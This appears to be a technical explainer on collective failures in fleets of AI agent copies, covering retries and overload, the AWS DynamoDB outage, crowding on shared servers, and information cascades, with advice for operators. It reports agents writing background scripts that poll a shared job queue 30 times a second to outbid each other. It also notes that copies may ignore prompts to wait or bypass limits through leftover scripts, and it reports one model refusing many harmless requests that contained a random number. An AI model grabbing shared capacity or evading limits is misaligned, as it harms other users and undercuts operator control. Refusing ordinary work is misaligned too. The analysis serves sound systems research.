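Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55% of cases, engineers ended the failure by directly reducing load, for example by refusing requests. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. The sample overrepresents severe failures because companies rarely publish reports on small ones. The researchers also had to judge some cases from incomplete accounts.

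Caches, like retries, can make a system vulnerable. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulations and emulated services to find such conditions in advance.

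### The AWS outage of October 2025

During an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, copies of one program conflicted with each other, and an overload continued after its cause was gone. The program was ordinary automation, not an AI agent. The outage lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, to 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

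Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database. Programs find it through DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan for which addresses DynamoDB's name should lead to. AWS runs three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, to apply these plans, so that the system keeps working if one copy fails.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It then ran into unusual delays and fell far behind.
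2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. That Enactor then started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address, replacing the newer one. It had made its check only at the start, and the result was out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in force. This left DynamoDB's name with no addresses and blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

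A lone Enactor could have been slow, but no other copy would have overtaken it and deleted its plan, so the outage was a fleet failure in the sense used here. Each copy followed a reasonable rule, and the fault appeared only under unusual timing. The numbered leases described earlier for slow lock holders could be adapted here. If the DNS system had refused any plan older than the one in force, it would have rejected the late update.

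AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 a.m., but its virtual machine service, EC2, still could not start new machines. A management program held a lease on each physical server and needed DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Leases had gradually expired across the fleet during the outage, and when the database came back, the program tried to re-establish them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse".

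The trigger was gone, but the program couldn't make progress until engineers reduced its load. They had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the program's hosts, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database recovered, every server had a lease again. A backlog of network updates then delayed new machines until 10:36 a.m.

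Because of that backlog, another automatic system checked the health of new machines before their network settings had arrived, so checks on working machines alternately failed and passed. The system then removed capacity that customers needed, and engineers turned off part of this automatic response at 9:36 a.m.

AWS planned to limit incoming work based on queue length, cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove, and test the lease program's recovery at scale. An operator of AI agents can copy the recovery test by stopping a whole test fleet and restarting it all at once, since recovery may put more load on a shared service than normal work does.

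### Copies that outbid one another

A fleet can also overload a service even if nothing has failed first, when each copy tries to get ahead of the rest. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

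A single copy that polls faster than the others probably gets more of its jobs through. When every copy polls faster, none gains an advantage and the polling traffic uses up the bandwidth. Anthropic doesn't report how many agents took part in that run or how many jobs the system could have accepted, so the experiment doesn't show how much output was lost. The company suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that the forum's success depends on the agents' prompts and motivations and on the model's willingness to collaborate.

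Some shared resources recover more slowly after heavy use, which leaves less for later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four households, each run by a copy of the same model, that drew on a shared energy reserve. They told each copy to keep its own electricity supply going and warned it that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The copies could see the level of the reserve, but could not communicate or see what the others took.

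The reserve S held at most K = 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and started half full. Ignoring wear on the storage, it regained

r × S × (1 − S/K)

each round. This amount is greatest when the reserve is half full. In the scarcest condition, r was 0.611, so a reserve of 30 kWh regained 9.2 kWh but a reserve of 15 kWh regained only 6.9. The four households together needed 11 kWh a round from it.

The researchers ran small models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families ten times each. When the reserve could regain at least 11 kWh a round, all three families preserved it almost perfectly. When it could regain at most 9.2 kWh, it was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. Each household needed 10 kWh a night, and the four could have closed the initial shortage by each saving about half a kWh. A planner that chose one policy for all four households kept the reserve healthy under the same rules.

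Asking the models to reason more helped only one of the three model families, Gemini, whose average shortfall below the half-full level dropped from 46% to 10%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cannot tell whether the copies planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve renewed itself, or failed to coordinate, and they did not test a remedy. But an operator can monitor whether total use exceeds the most that the resource can regain.

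A test with four copies may not reveal that a larger fleet will overload a shared resource. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had three small models write strategies for sharing a renewable resource, then played the strategies against one another in groups of up to 256. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in every group of four, even when the prompt had asked for selfish ones. In groups of 64, its strategies reached only 50% of the possible range of results, even when the prompt had asked for all of them to serve the group. Under the same instruction, strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every group size, so this weakness depends on the model.

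### When more copies finish less work

Adding more copies to a resource already at capacity leaves total output unchanged if the copies only have to wait their turn. Output falls when overload creates extra work, such as repeating a request or restarting a task that ran out of memory.

Operators who run their own model servers can see this in the server's cache. After each call, the server keeps its intermediate results for the text it has processed, so the next call processes only new text. These results occupy scarce memory on the GPUs, the chips that run the model. While a copy waits for a tool, the server may delete its results to make room for another copy. When the first copy returns, the server has to process its entire context again, which may push out a third copy's results.

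Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, recorded this cycle in a large group of agents running DeepSeek-V3. The cache worked well while the contexts were short. As they grew, the memory stayed nearly full but the cache became much less useful, and this phase took up over 90% of the run. Repeated processing accounted for 49% of the total time. Adding agents during this phase reduced total throughput. *ThunderAgent* (2026), using a different model, found that the same effect made individual requests take up to 7.14 times as long.

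A fixed limit on the number of agents doesn't suit such a system. A cache with room for 2 million tokens can hold 200 contexts of 10,000 tokens but only 50 of 40,000, so 100 agents that fit at first will overflow it as their contexts grow. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted the number of active agents according to how well the cache was working. They paused whole agents instead of single requests, so that agents already admitted could keep their cached results while waiting for tools. This method raised throughput by up to 4.09 times for Qwen3-32B and up to 1.90 times for DeepSeek-V3.

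Overload on an ordinary computer is easier to reproduce. In *ToolSched*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026) took 75 command-line tasks that their agent could complete within the time limit and ran them on one machine with 4 GB of memory. They compared starting all the tasks at once, reserving each task's peak needs for its whole duration, and scheduling each command separately.

| Method | Tasks completed | Total time | Commands per second |
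|---|---|---|---|
| No scheduling | 64 of 75 | 3,392 s | 0.462 |
| Fixed reservation | 75 of 75 | 6,837 s | 0.285 |
| ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 s | 0.598 |

Each agent states how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a command will need, and ToolSched delays the command until there is room. To the agent, the command only seems slow. All the memory a command needs must be free before it starts, because a command that runs out of memory fails. ToolSched can somewhat overload processors and disks, since this only slows commands down.

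The agents' own estimates of memory use were wrong by 420 MB on average, a large error on a 4 GB machine. ToolSched corrected new estimates by comparing earlier ones with measured use, which cut the error to 43 MB. When a command still ran out of memory, ToolSched undid the command's changes to files if necessary and ran it again later. The results in the table come from a single machine, and this version of the paper has no statistics from repeated runs, so the 29% gain in commands per second is less certain than the gap between fixed reservation and scheduling.

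When comparing throughput at several fleet sizes, an operator should also record how many requests and tokens each finished task uses. If these numbers rise as the fleet grows, the fleet is probably repeating work, even if total output has not yet fallen.

### Choosing the controls

Admission control limits how many copies or requests can be active at once. The limit can be fixed, but a service's capacity often varies. *HiveMind* uses a method from internet traffic control that raises the limit slowly while answers come back quickly and halves it after an error or a slow period. If the limit is 10, one error cuts it to 5, and returning to 10 takes ten intervals of quick answers.

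A per-copy budget stops one copy from using all of a shared service's capacity. If 1,000 copies share a service that handles 100 requests a second, an equal share is one request every ten seconds. Such a budget would have prevented the polling race in Anthropic's job queue if the copies could not exceed it. Equal shares waste capacity when many copies are idle. Fixed reservations caused a similar problem in ToolSched, where they doubled the running time. Shares can instead depend on how important each copy's work is, but someone has to set the priorities. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), agents for different users shared a budget, and a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results.

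Queues absorb short bursts but need a maximum length. If the service handles 100 requests a second and copies time out after 5 seconds, any request with more than 500 ahead of it will be answered too late. The service should refuse such requests immediately and discard queued ones whose senders have timed out. When capacity is very short, the operator can hold back less urgent work. During its outage, AWS slowed background jobs on one service so that requests needing a quick answer could get through.

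Retry limits have to cover every layer that retries. If a software library, the scaffolding and the agent each make three attempts, one failure can produce 27 requests. Zou and colleagues point out that an agent that doesn't know why a command failed may retry continuously and make a resource shortage worse. One remedy is to let only one layer retry and cap retries across the whole fleet, for example at 10% of new requests. Retries then add at most 10% to the load, however many copies fail.

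A circuit breaker stops requests to a failing service. In *HiveMind*, the breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, refuses all requests for 10 seconds and then lets one through as a test. If that request succeeds, traffic resumes. The fleet needs a shared breaker, because 1,000 separate ones that opened together would send their 1,000 test requests together. Traffic should resume gradually, or the waiting copies may overload the service again.

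HiveMind combines all these controls in one program between the agents and the model service. In the simulations with a limit of 50 requests a minute, it cut the failure rate from 100% to 10% with 10 agents, 10% with 20 and zero with 50. The runs took longer because agents waited instead of failing early. The researchers then switched off parts of the program in a simulation of their 11-agent incident.

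| Controls in use | Agents that failed, of 11 |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| All except admission control | 0 |
| All except tracking of rate limits | 0 |
| All except the adjustable limit and circuit breaker | 1 |
| All except central retries | 7 |
| Admission control only | 9 |

The researchers conclude that central retries matter most. But this simulation also made 13% of requests fail at random, so even a lone agent that needed ten calls in a row to succeed would finish only 25% of the time. The table is therefore mostly evidence that agents need something to retry for them, and is weaker evidence about preventing overload. It is also based on few agents. In the main test of the same scenario, 2 of 11 agents (18%) failed with every control in use. Tests with real models on local servers had no failures with or without HiveMind, because those servers queued excess requests.

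All these controls work better in ordinary software than in the prompt, because copies competing for slots have a reason to ignore a request to wait. Only the controlling program should hold the API key. Otherwise, a background script that a copy left running can contact the service directly and bypass the limits.

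## Spreading copies across options when they cannot see one another's choices

Rate limits and queues keep total demand within what a service can handle. They don't help when several services together have enough capacity for the fleet but every copy picks the same one. If the copies choose at the same moment, none of them can see which services the others are choosing.

The standard version of this problem is the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994 and which Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) describe in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*. El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. An evening there is pleasant unless the crowd exceeds some threshold, such as 60% of the people who might come. Everyone knows the attendance on past Thursdays and has to decide independently whether to go. One person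 might expect the same number as last week, another the average of the past month. But a forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet evening and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. If all the players follow the same fixed rule, they all choose the same side and lose.

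People can sometimes manage such situations without a leader. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments in which people decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with limited room. The number who entered settled near the market's capacity, although individual choices remained hard to predict. Other experiments with people found large swings.

Copies of a language model can easily make a forecast wrong by all acting on it. Ezaki and colleagues gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could take six jobs per round and server B could take two. Each copy's only goal was to finish its own job. When the copies could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 chose A, the ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the remaining eight all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. Jobs waited 1.25 rounds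 on average, compared with 0.83 when the researchers hid the counts. A perfect split would have reduced the average to 0.5.

In a large fleet, even a weak correlation between copies is enough to cause overload. If each of N copies requests a resource with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' choices, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Suppose 100 copies each request a service half the time, and the service can handle 60 requests at once. If the copies choose independently, demand has a standard deviation of 5 and exceeds 60 about 2% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of copies' choices raises the standard deviation to 16.5. If demand is roughly normally distributed, it then exceeds 60 about a quarter of the time.

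### Nine copies and two servers

The main experiment by Ezaki and colleagues isolates a single choice. Server A has been down and has just recovered, but the status report that every copy reads is two rounds old and still lists it as unavailable. Nine jobs remain, with one round left before the deadline. A can finish six jobs and B two, so one job has to fail whatever the copies do. If m copies choose A and the rest choose B, the number of finished jobs is

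C(m) = min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)

| Copies choosing A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

A scheduler that sends seven copies to A and two to B finishes eight jobs every time. Copies with identical inputs can't arrange this, because each draws its choice from the same distribution. If each chooses A independently with probability p, the expected number of finished jobs is

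E = Σ [9! / (m! (9 − m)!)] × pᵐ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵐ × C(m), summed over m from 0 to 9

The expected number of finished jobs is 6 at p = 1, when all nine copies choose A, and peaks at 7.40 when p is about 0.74. Even then, the copies finish all eight possible jobs only about 54% of the time, because the number choosing A varies from one group to the next.

Self-interested players who knew all the numbers would do almost as well. In equilibrium, each chooses A with probability 0.81, and 7.29 jobs finish on average. Everyone choosing A is not an equilibrium, because each copy would then succeed with probability 6/9, and any one of them could succeed for certain by moving to B alone. But if every copy reasoned this way and moved, only two jobs would finish.

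### What the models did with good news

The researchers gave all nine copies a record showing that a request to A had succeeded in the previous round. They ran 24 groups of each of five models, so each condition contains 216 choices per model.

| Model | Choices of A after the record | Jobs finished without the record | With the record | With the record and a private random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
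| GPT-6 Luna | 215 | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 216 | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 212 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69 | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

The record was accurate, and four of the five models used it correctly. It helped GPT-6.1 Sol a lot, because nearly all of that model's copies chose the small server without it. For the other models, the record changed which server was crowded without clearly increasing the work done. Gemini's copies split between the servers but favored the small one. No model reached 7.40 with the record alone.

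Telling the copies about the competition did not solve the problem. When the prompt stated that nine copies were active, Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time. GPT-6 Luna went from choosing A 71% of the time to 92% with one layout of the status report, and from 100% to 80% with another. In earlier route-choice experiments by the same researchers, a warning that others might follow the same advice also failed, because every agent received the warning and reacted similarly.

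Crowding can also occur when copies first try the recovered server, A. At an earlier stage, with twelve jobs left and no success record, none of 1,152 choices went to A when the prompt did not explain that A might recover. After the researchers added a 69-word explanation and used a report that dated each server's figures separately, 58% of GPT-6 Luna's copies and 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5's tried A. Luna's groups finished 7.5 jobs on average, and Haiku's finished 6.1. One copy would have been enough to find out whether A was working, so an operator should assign that test to one copy instead of encouraging them all to explore.

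### What a private number changes

For the last column of the table, the researchers added one line to each copy's input containing a random number between 0 and 1, with no instruction about its use. To test whether the number itself helped or only the difference between copies, they compared two ways of distributing the same 24 numbers. Either all nine copies in a group saw the same number, or each saw a different one. Both versions used the same set of prompts, grouped differently.

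| Model | No number | One number for the whole group | A different number for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol chose A 160 times with common numbers and 158 times with different ones, so its overall rate of choosing A barely changed, but the results within groups did. With common numbers, every copy chose A in 17 of the 24 groups, while in the other seven most copies chose B and only two to four jobs were finished. With different numbers, nine groups finished all eight jobs. This matches what the same researchers found with shared identifiers and also shows that a common number can be worse than none.

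In a separate test, Sol's copies each had a number labeled "private_draw". They never chose B when their number was below 0.7, and chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. Nobody had told them to use the number this way, though the label may have suggested it. The researchers did not test whether an ordinary private identifier would work as well.

The remedy fails with models that ignore the number. Claude Haiku 5.5 never reacted to it, and GPT-6 Luna's small improvement could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 72 of 216 requests that contained a number, and the simulator counted each refusal as waiting.

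### When crowding costs nothing

Copies that all choose the same server waste work only if that server can't finish the jobs in time. Suppose n jobs remain, the copies have h rounds left, the popular server can finish a jobs per round and the other b. Ezaki and colleagues calculate the number of jobs lost by sending everyone to the popular server as

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

With nine jobs, one round and capacities of six and two, this is 8 − 6 = 2. It is zero with six jobs, because they all fit on A, and with nine jobs and two rounds, because A can finish all nine by itself. Claude Haiku 5.5's groups matched the formula in every case. Unanimity alone is therefore no reason to intervene, but it can still delay jobs without making them miss the deadline. In the two-round case, three jobs wait for the second round when everyone chooses A, compared with one under a good split.

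The formula also shows when more capacity elsewhere will not help. If A can finish only three jobs, the loss is still two because B is still idle. In that setting, sharing the success record reduced the number of jobs GPT-6 Luna finished from 4.71 to 3.75, out of a possible five. Without the record, about a third of its copies had chosen A, which happened to be nearly the right share.

### Whether capable models crowd more

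Several studies from 2026 suggest that stronger models may make such crowding worse. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. In it, 11 agents played the minority game, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own record, then chose a side. Winners scored +1 and losers −1. The table shows average scores per round.

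| Copies of Pro among the 11 | Pro's score | Flash-Lite's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | |

Average scores are negative because at most five of the 11 players can win. If every player flipped a coin, the average would be about −0.25. A group of Flash-Lite copies did about that well, and a group of Pro copies did clearly worse.

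Chong and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Suppose the ordinary agents lean toward one side, each choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε, and a stronger agent detects the lean and chooses the other side with probability q. One such agent usually wins. But as more agents use the same rule, they eventually become the majority on the side they all chose. This happens when their share of the population passes

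f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

The researchers estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which gives a threshold of 14%, or between one and two agents in 11. The measured advantage disappeared at about 13%. When the strong model follows its rule more reliably, the threshold is lower and the loss beyond it is larger.

Private random numbers did not restore Pro's advantage, and the single Pro agent also lost its edge. Pro's choices matched the simplest rule for using the number, choosing one side if it was below one half, only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Under the formula for large populations, each of six Pro copies among 11 agents would have to replace its choice with a coin flip about 86% of the time to keep the copies from becoming the majority, which would leave little reason to pay for the stronger model.

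This was a pilot with one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs per condition. The single Pro agent's advantage is well within the noise. The loss with six copies was large in both runs, but any shared rule, even one unrelated to the crowd, would produce nearly the same loss, because six agents that make the same choice are always in the majority. The result therefore doesn't show that Pro's reasoning about the crowd caused the loss.

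Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, make a stronger claim, that more capable agents increase the rate of system failure. In their version of the El Farol problem, four agents shared a resource with room for two. Groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent had independently requested it with probability 1/2, they would have overloaded it in 5/16 of rounds, or about 31%.

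The comparison with random choice is more convincing than the one between model sizes, because the runs with different model sizes also differed in how the researchers added randomness and in the personalities they assigned, such as "optimist" or "risk-averse". Among groups of three agents that all had one personality, overload ranged from 25% to 89%, so a slightly different mix of personalities could explain the whole gap of 19 percentage points between larger and smaller models. The authors acknowledge that they did not control for this. The paper classifies 19 of 20 agents in its four-agent runs with large models as a type that took part in overload in 21% of rounds on average. If a resource with room for two is overloaded 72.5% of the time, the average agent must take part in overload in at least 54% of rounds, so the 21% and 72.5% figures can't both describe the same runs. Most of the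 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, were already old when the paper appeared.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) uses "intelligence" to mean that agents use different models and learn from results whether to follow or oppose their model's forecast. The seven agents' models stayed small throughout, with GPT-2 and the others ranging from 124 to 410 million parameters. Greater sophistication of this kind increased overload when the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, and reduced it when there was room for more.

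Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software. But the simplest fleet in the comparison is a calculation in which each agent flips a coin weighted to match the capacity exactly. The two-server experiment shows that real copies of a cheap model don't behave that way. In Johnson's comparison, identical models that also learned from results did worst. When capacity was plentiful, the most sophisticated fleet rarely overloaded the resource, partly because only three or four agents requested it at a time, even when it had room for more.

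More capable models didn't consistently do better in the two-server results either. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned at medium effort before answering, yet their copies crowded onto A as completely as those of Claude Haiku 5.5. Sol made good use of private numbers, but so did Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that used minimal reasoning. An operator has no reason from this evidence to expect copies of a more capable model to spread out, and the evidence is too weak to justify choosing a less capable model for safety.

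### Choosing a remedy

Ezaki and colleagues also tried explicit rules. For a partial rule, they told copies with a private number below 0.22 (close to 2/9) to choose B and let the others choose freely. For a complete rule, they also told the others to choose A. The table compares these remedies with the alternatives.

| Method | Jobs finished on average, of 8 |
|---|---|
| Success record only | 4.88–6.04 |
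| Private number without a rule | 5.71–7.50, depending on the model |
| Partial rule | 5.25–7.67 |
| Complete rule | 7.42–7.46 |
| Best independent random choice (calculated) | 7.40 |
| Assignment by code (calculated) | 8 |

Assignment by ordinary code is the only method here that can fill both servers every time. It requires a scheduler with current information on which jobs are waiting and how much room each server has. With outdated information, the scheduler can do worse than the copies. A scheduler that relied on the old status report would have sent nothing to A and finished two jobs, while copies that all followed the success record finished six. The scheduler therefore needs a way to test servers that are listed as down. Assignment by code is also unavailable when the copies work for different customers and nobody has the authority to assign them.

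To spread copies across options, the instructions have to say which choice goes with which role, not just assign the roles. In *Theory of Scene*, copies running at temperature zero failed every episode in which they had to choose different targets, even though they knew which of them was the leader and which was the follower.

The complete rule does this without a scheduler that tracks every job. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 followed it in every case, and GPT-6 Luna broke it only twice in 216 choices. The copies still finished fewer than eight jobs on average, because sometimes no copy or only one drew a number below 0.22, and sometimes four or more did. Numbering the copies in each group from 1 to 9 and sending 1 and 2 to B would remove that variation, as long as nine copies are waiting. The threshold also has to match the servers' capacities. If those capacities were reversed, copies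 following the same rule would finish about four of a possible eight jobs.

The partial rule is unreliable because it leaves most of the decision to the model. In one test, it raised Claude Haiku 5.5's result from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered GPT-6 Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25. The Luna copies that were free to choose sent more than half their requests to B, adding to those the rule had already sent there. In a later test, where the copies were also told how many of them were active, Luna's result was 7.67.

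Independent random draws work better for large fleets than for small ones. Suppose 800 copies share two servers, one with room for 600 and the other for 200, and each copy chooses the larger with probability 0.75. Random variation wastes about ten places, or 1.2% of capacity. If all 800 chose the larger server, 200 places would go unused. Software should make both the draw and the final choice, since some models ignore the number drawn. Mori and Johnson suggest that a language model could set the probability and leave each draw to ordinary code. This fails if the probability is wrong, for example because a server has lost capacity since the model set the probability.

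Staggered information means telling only some of the copies about a change, or telling them at different times. Based on the choices measured above, an operator who showed the success record to seven copies and withheld it from two could expect almost eight finished jobs with GPT-6.1 Sol, because its uninformed copies nearly always chose B. The same plan would finish about seven jobs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and just over six with Claude Opus 5.5, whose uninformed copies mostly chose A anyway. These figures are calculated, and Ezaki and colleagues did not test such a plan. The figures also depend on how often uninformed copies choose A, which can vary even when the prompt stays the same. In four measurements with one prompt, the share of uninformed GPT-6 Luna copies that chose A ranged from 27% to 52%.

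In the closest experiment, ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5 7B played six games, including a version of El Farol (Ilami and Heydari, 2026, *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*). The researchers varied how much each copy saw of the others' past choices, and whether it saw more of them early or late in the game. In El Farol, seeing more made the group's result worse, and the timing made no statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers changed the timing for the group as a whole, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from informing copies one after another. Doing so takes time, though, and can't help when all the copies have to choose before the same deadline.

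## Judging when copies will follow one another

Copies that choose one after another may be able to see what earlier copies chose. If each option has limited capacity, this helps them avoid the crowded ones. But if all the copies are looking for one right answer, such as the cause of a bug, each earlier choice looks like evidence, and a mistake by the first few can spread to all the copies.

### How sensible imitation goes wrong

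Two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that people can follow one another even when everyone reasons correctly. In an information cascade, each newcomer ignores their own evidence because the earlier choices outweigh it.

Suppose a bug is in module A, but the copies start out thinking it is equally likely to be in A or B. They investigate one at a time. Each copy runs its own test, which points to the right module two times in three. It can also see which module each earlier copy named, but not the earlier test results. It then names the module it considers more likely, or picks one at random if the evidence is balanced.

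1. The first copy follows its own test.
2. The second copy names the same module if its test agrees. If its test disagrees, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin.
3. Both copies name A with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and both name B with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third copy is in the position of the first.
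4. If the first two agree, the third names the same module whatever its own test shows. Two matching verdicts favor a module by 5 to 2, and a contrary test only reduces this to 5 to 4.
5. The fourth copy learns nothing from the third, which would have agreed in any case. It therefore faces the same odds and makes the same choice, and so does every copy after it.

The fleet settles on the wrong module with probability 2/9 ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29% of the time. A lone copy would be wrong 33% of the time, so adding imitators barely helps. If 101 copies instead ran their tests independently and a program counted the results, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Copies of one model rarely make such independent errors, so a real fleet would gain less from counting.

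Cascades start quickly. The chance that none has begun after six copies have given their verdicts is (2/9)³, or about 1%. Even when a hundred copies give the same verdict, their agreement may rest on one test and one coin toss.

A cascade is also easy to break. If the operator publishes one more test result that points against the cascade, the odds fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and a new copy whose own test also points against it will follow that test. Small changes to the procedure help too. If copies with balanced evidence follow their own test instead of flipping a coin, the fleet settles on the wrong module one time in five. If the first 25 copies give their verdicts without seeing one another's, and the rest follow the majority, the fleet is wrong about 4% of the time. The best change is for copies to pass on their test results instead of their verdicts, which preserves all the evidence.

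### Songs, people and models

Real copies may give earlier choices more or less weight than they deserve. Hashemi and colleagues measured this in October 2026 by adapting Music Lab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. In the original, participants were divided among parallel "worlds", where they could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. In some worlds they could see how often others had downloaded each song, and in one they couldn't.

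The new version used 48 newly generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent picked four titles, read those lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Agents acted one after another, and each had a persona with an age, gender, country and favorite genres. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 worlds:

- One independent world of 1,440 agents, which saw nothing of the others' choices.
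- Eight worlds of 720 agents with weak influence, in which agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the titles in random order.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents with strong influence, in which the titles were also sorted by that number.

To measure how far a world strayed from independent judgment, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations there, pᵢ, with its share in the independent world, qᵢ:

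divergence = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical.

| Comparison | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence of the models, relative to people | about 9 times | about 4 times |
| Non-reasoning models, relative to reasoning models | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Human worlds that moved back toward the songs' own appeal | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Sorting the songs increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models, but the gap between models and people was smaller under strong influence because people's divergence rose even more. The ratios can also mislead, because divergence grows faster than the shift in choices. If two songs are equally appealing, moving from a 60–40 split to a 90–10 split makes the shift four times as large but the divergence about 18 times as large.

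Models that reason before answering followed the crowd less. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. GPT-5 nano was the only reasoning model that diverged as much as some non-reasoning models. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also diverged less, clearly under strong influence and less certainly under weak influence. In the minority game, copies of the stronger model crowded more, but they chose simultaneously and couldn't see one another's choices, so the two results don't conflict.

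Under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did, in all 13 models. Parallel worlds with the same model and songs therefore ended up with different hits. People's choices drifted back toward the songs' independent appeal in the second half of nearly every world. The models' choices showed no consistent drift either way, although they might have drifted back in a longer run. Letting agents preview 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding of non-reasoning models overall, but lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 didn't.

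The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with people, because the people heard music, chose how many songs to try and, when influence was weak, saw a grid instead of a list. The task also had no right answer and didn't reward accuracy, so recommending a popular song wasn't necessarily a mistake. Hashemi and colleagues caution that harder tasks, direct communication or incentives to conform could produce stronger cascades.

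An operator can use this design for a real decision by running the copies once with earlier choices hidden and several times with them visible. The operator needs several runs with choices visible because one run can't show how much the outcome depends on what the first few copies chose.

### When the lone dissenter is right

Following the majority is most harmful when the decisive facts are spread across the group. Suppose four copies must choose between databases X and Y. All four know the same three advantages of X, and each knows one advantage of Y that the others don't. Each copy therefore counts three advantages for X and one for Y, but if they shared everything, they would count four for Y and three for X. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

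Anthropic gave groups of four copies problems of this kind, such as hiring or buying property, to discuss and then vote on. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so in 17–36% of episodes, although a single copy with all the facts was almost always right. Four voters tossing coins would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so the weakest groups did worse than chance. Anthropic finds that the models' results match a pattern seen in human groups, where people often fail to mention what only they know, or drop it once a consensus has formed.

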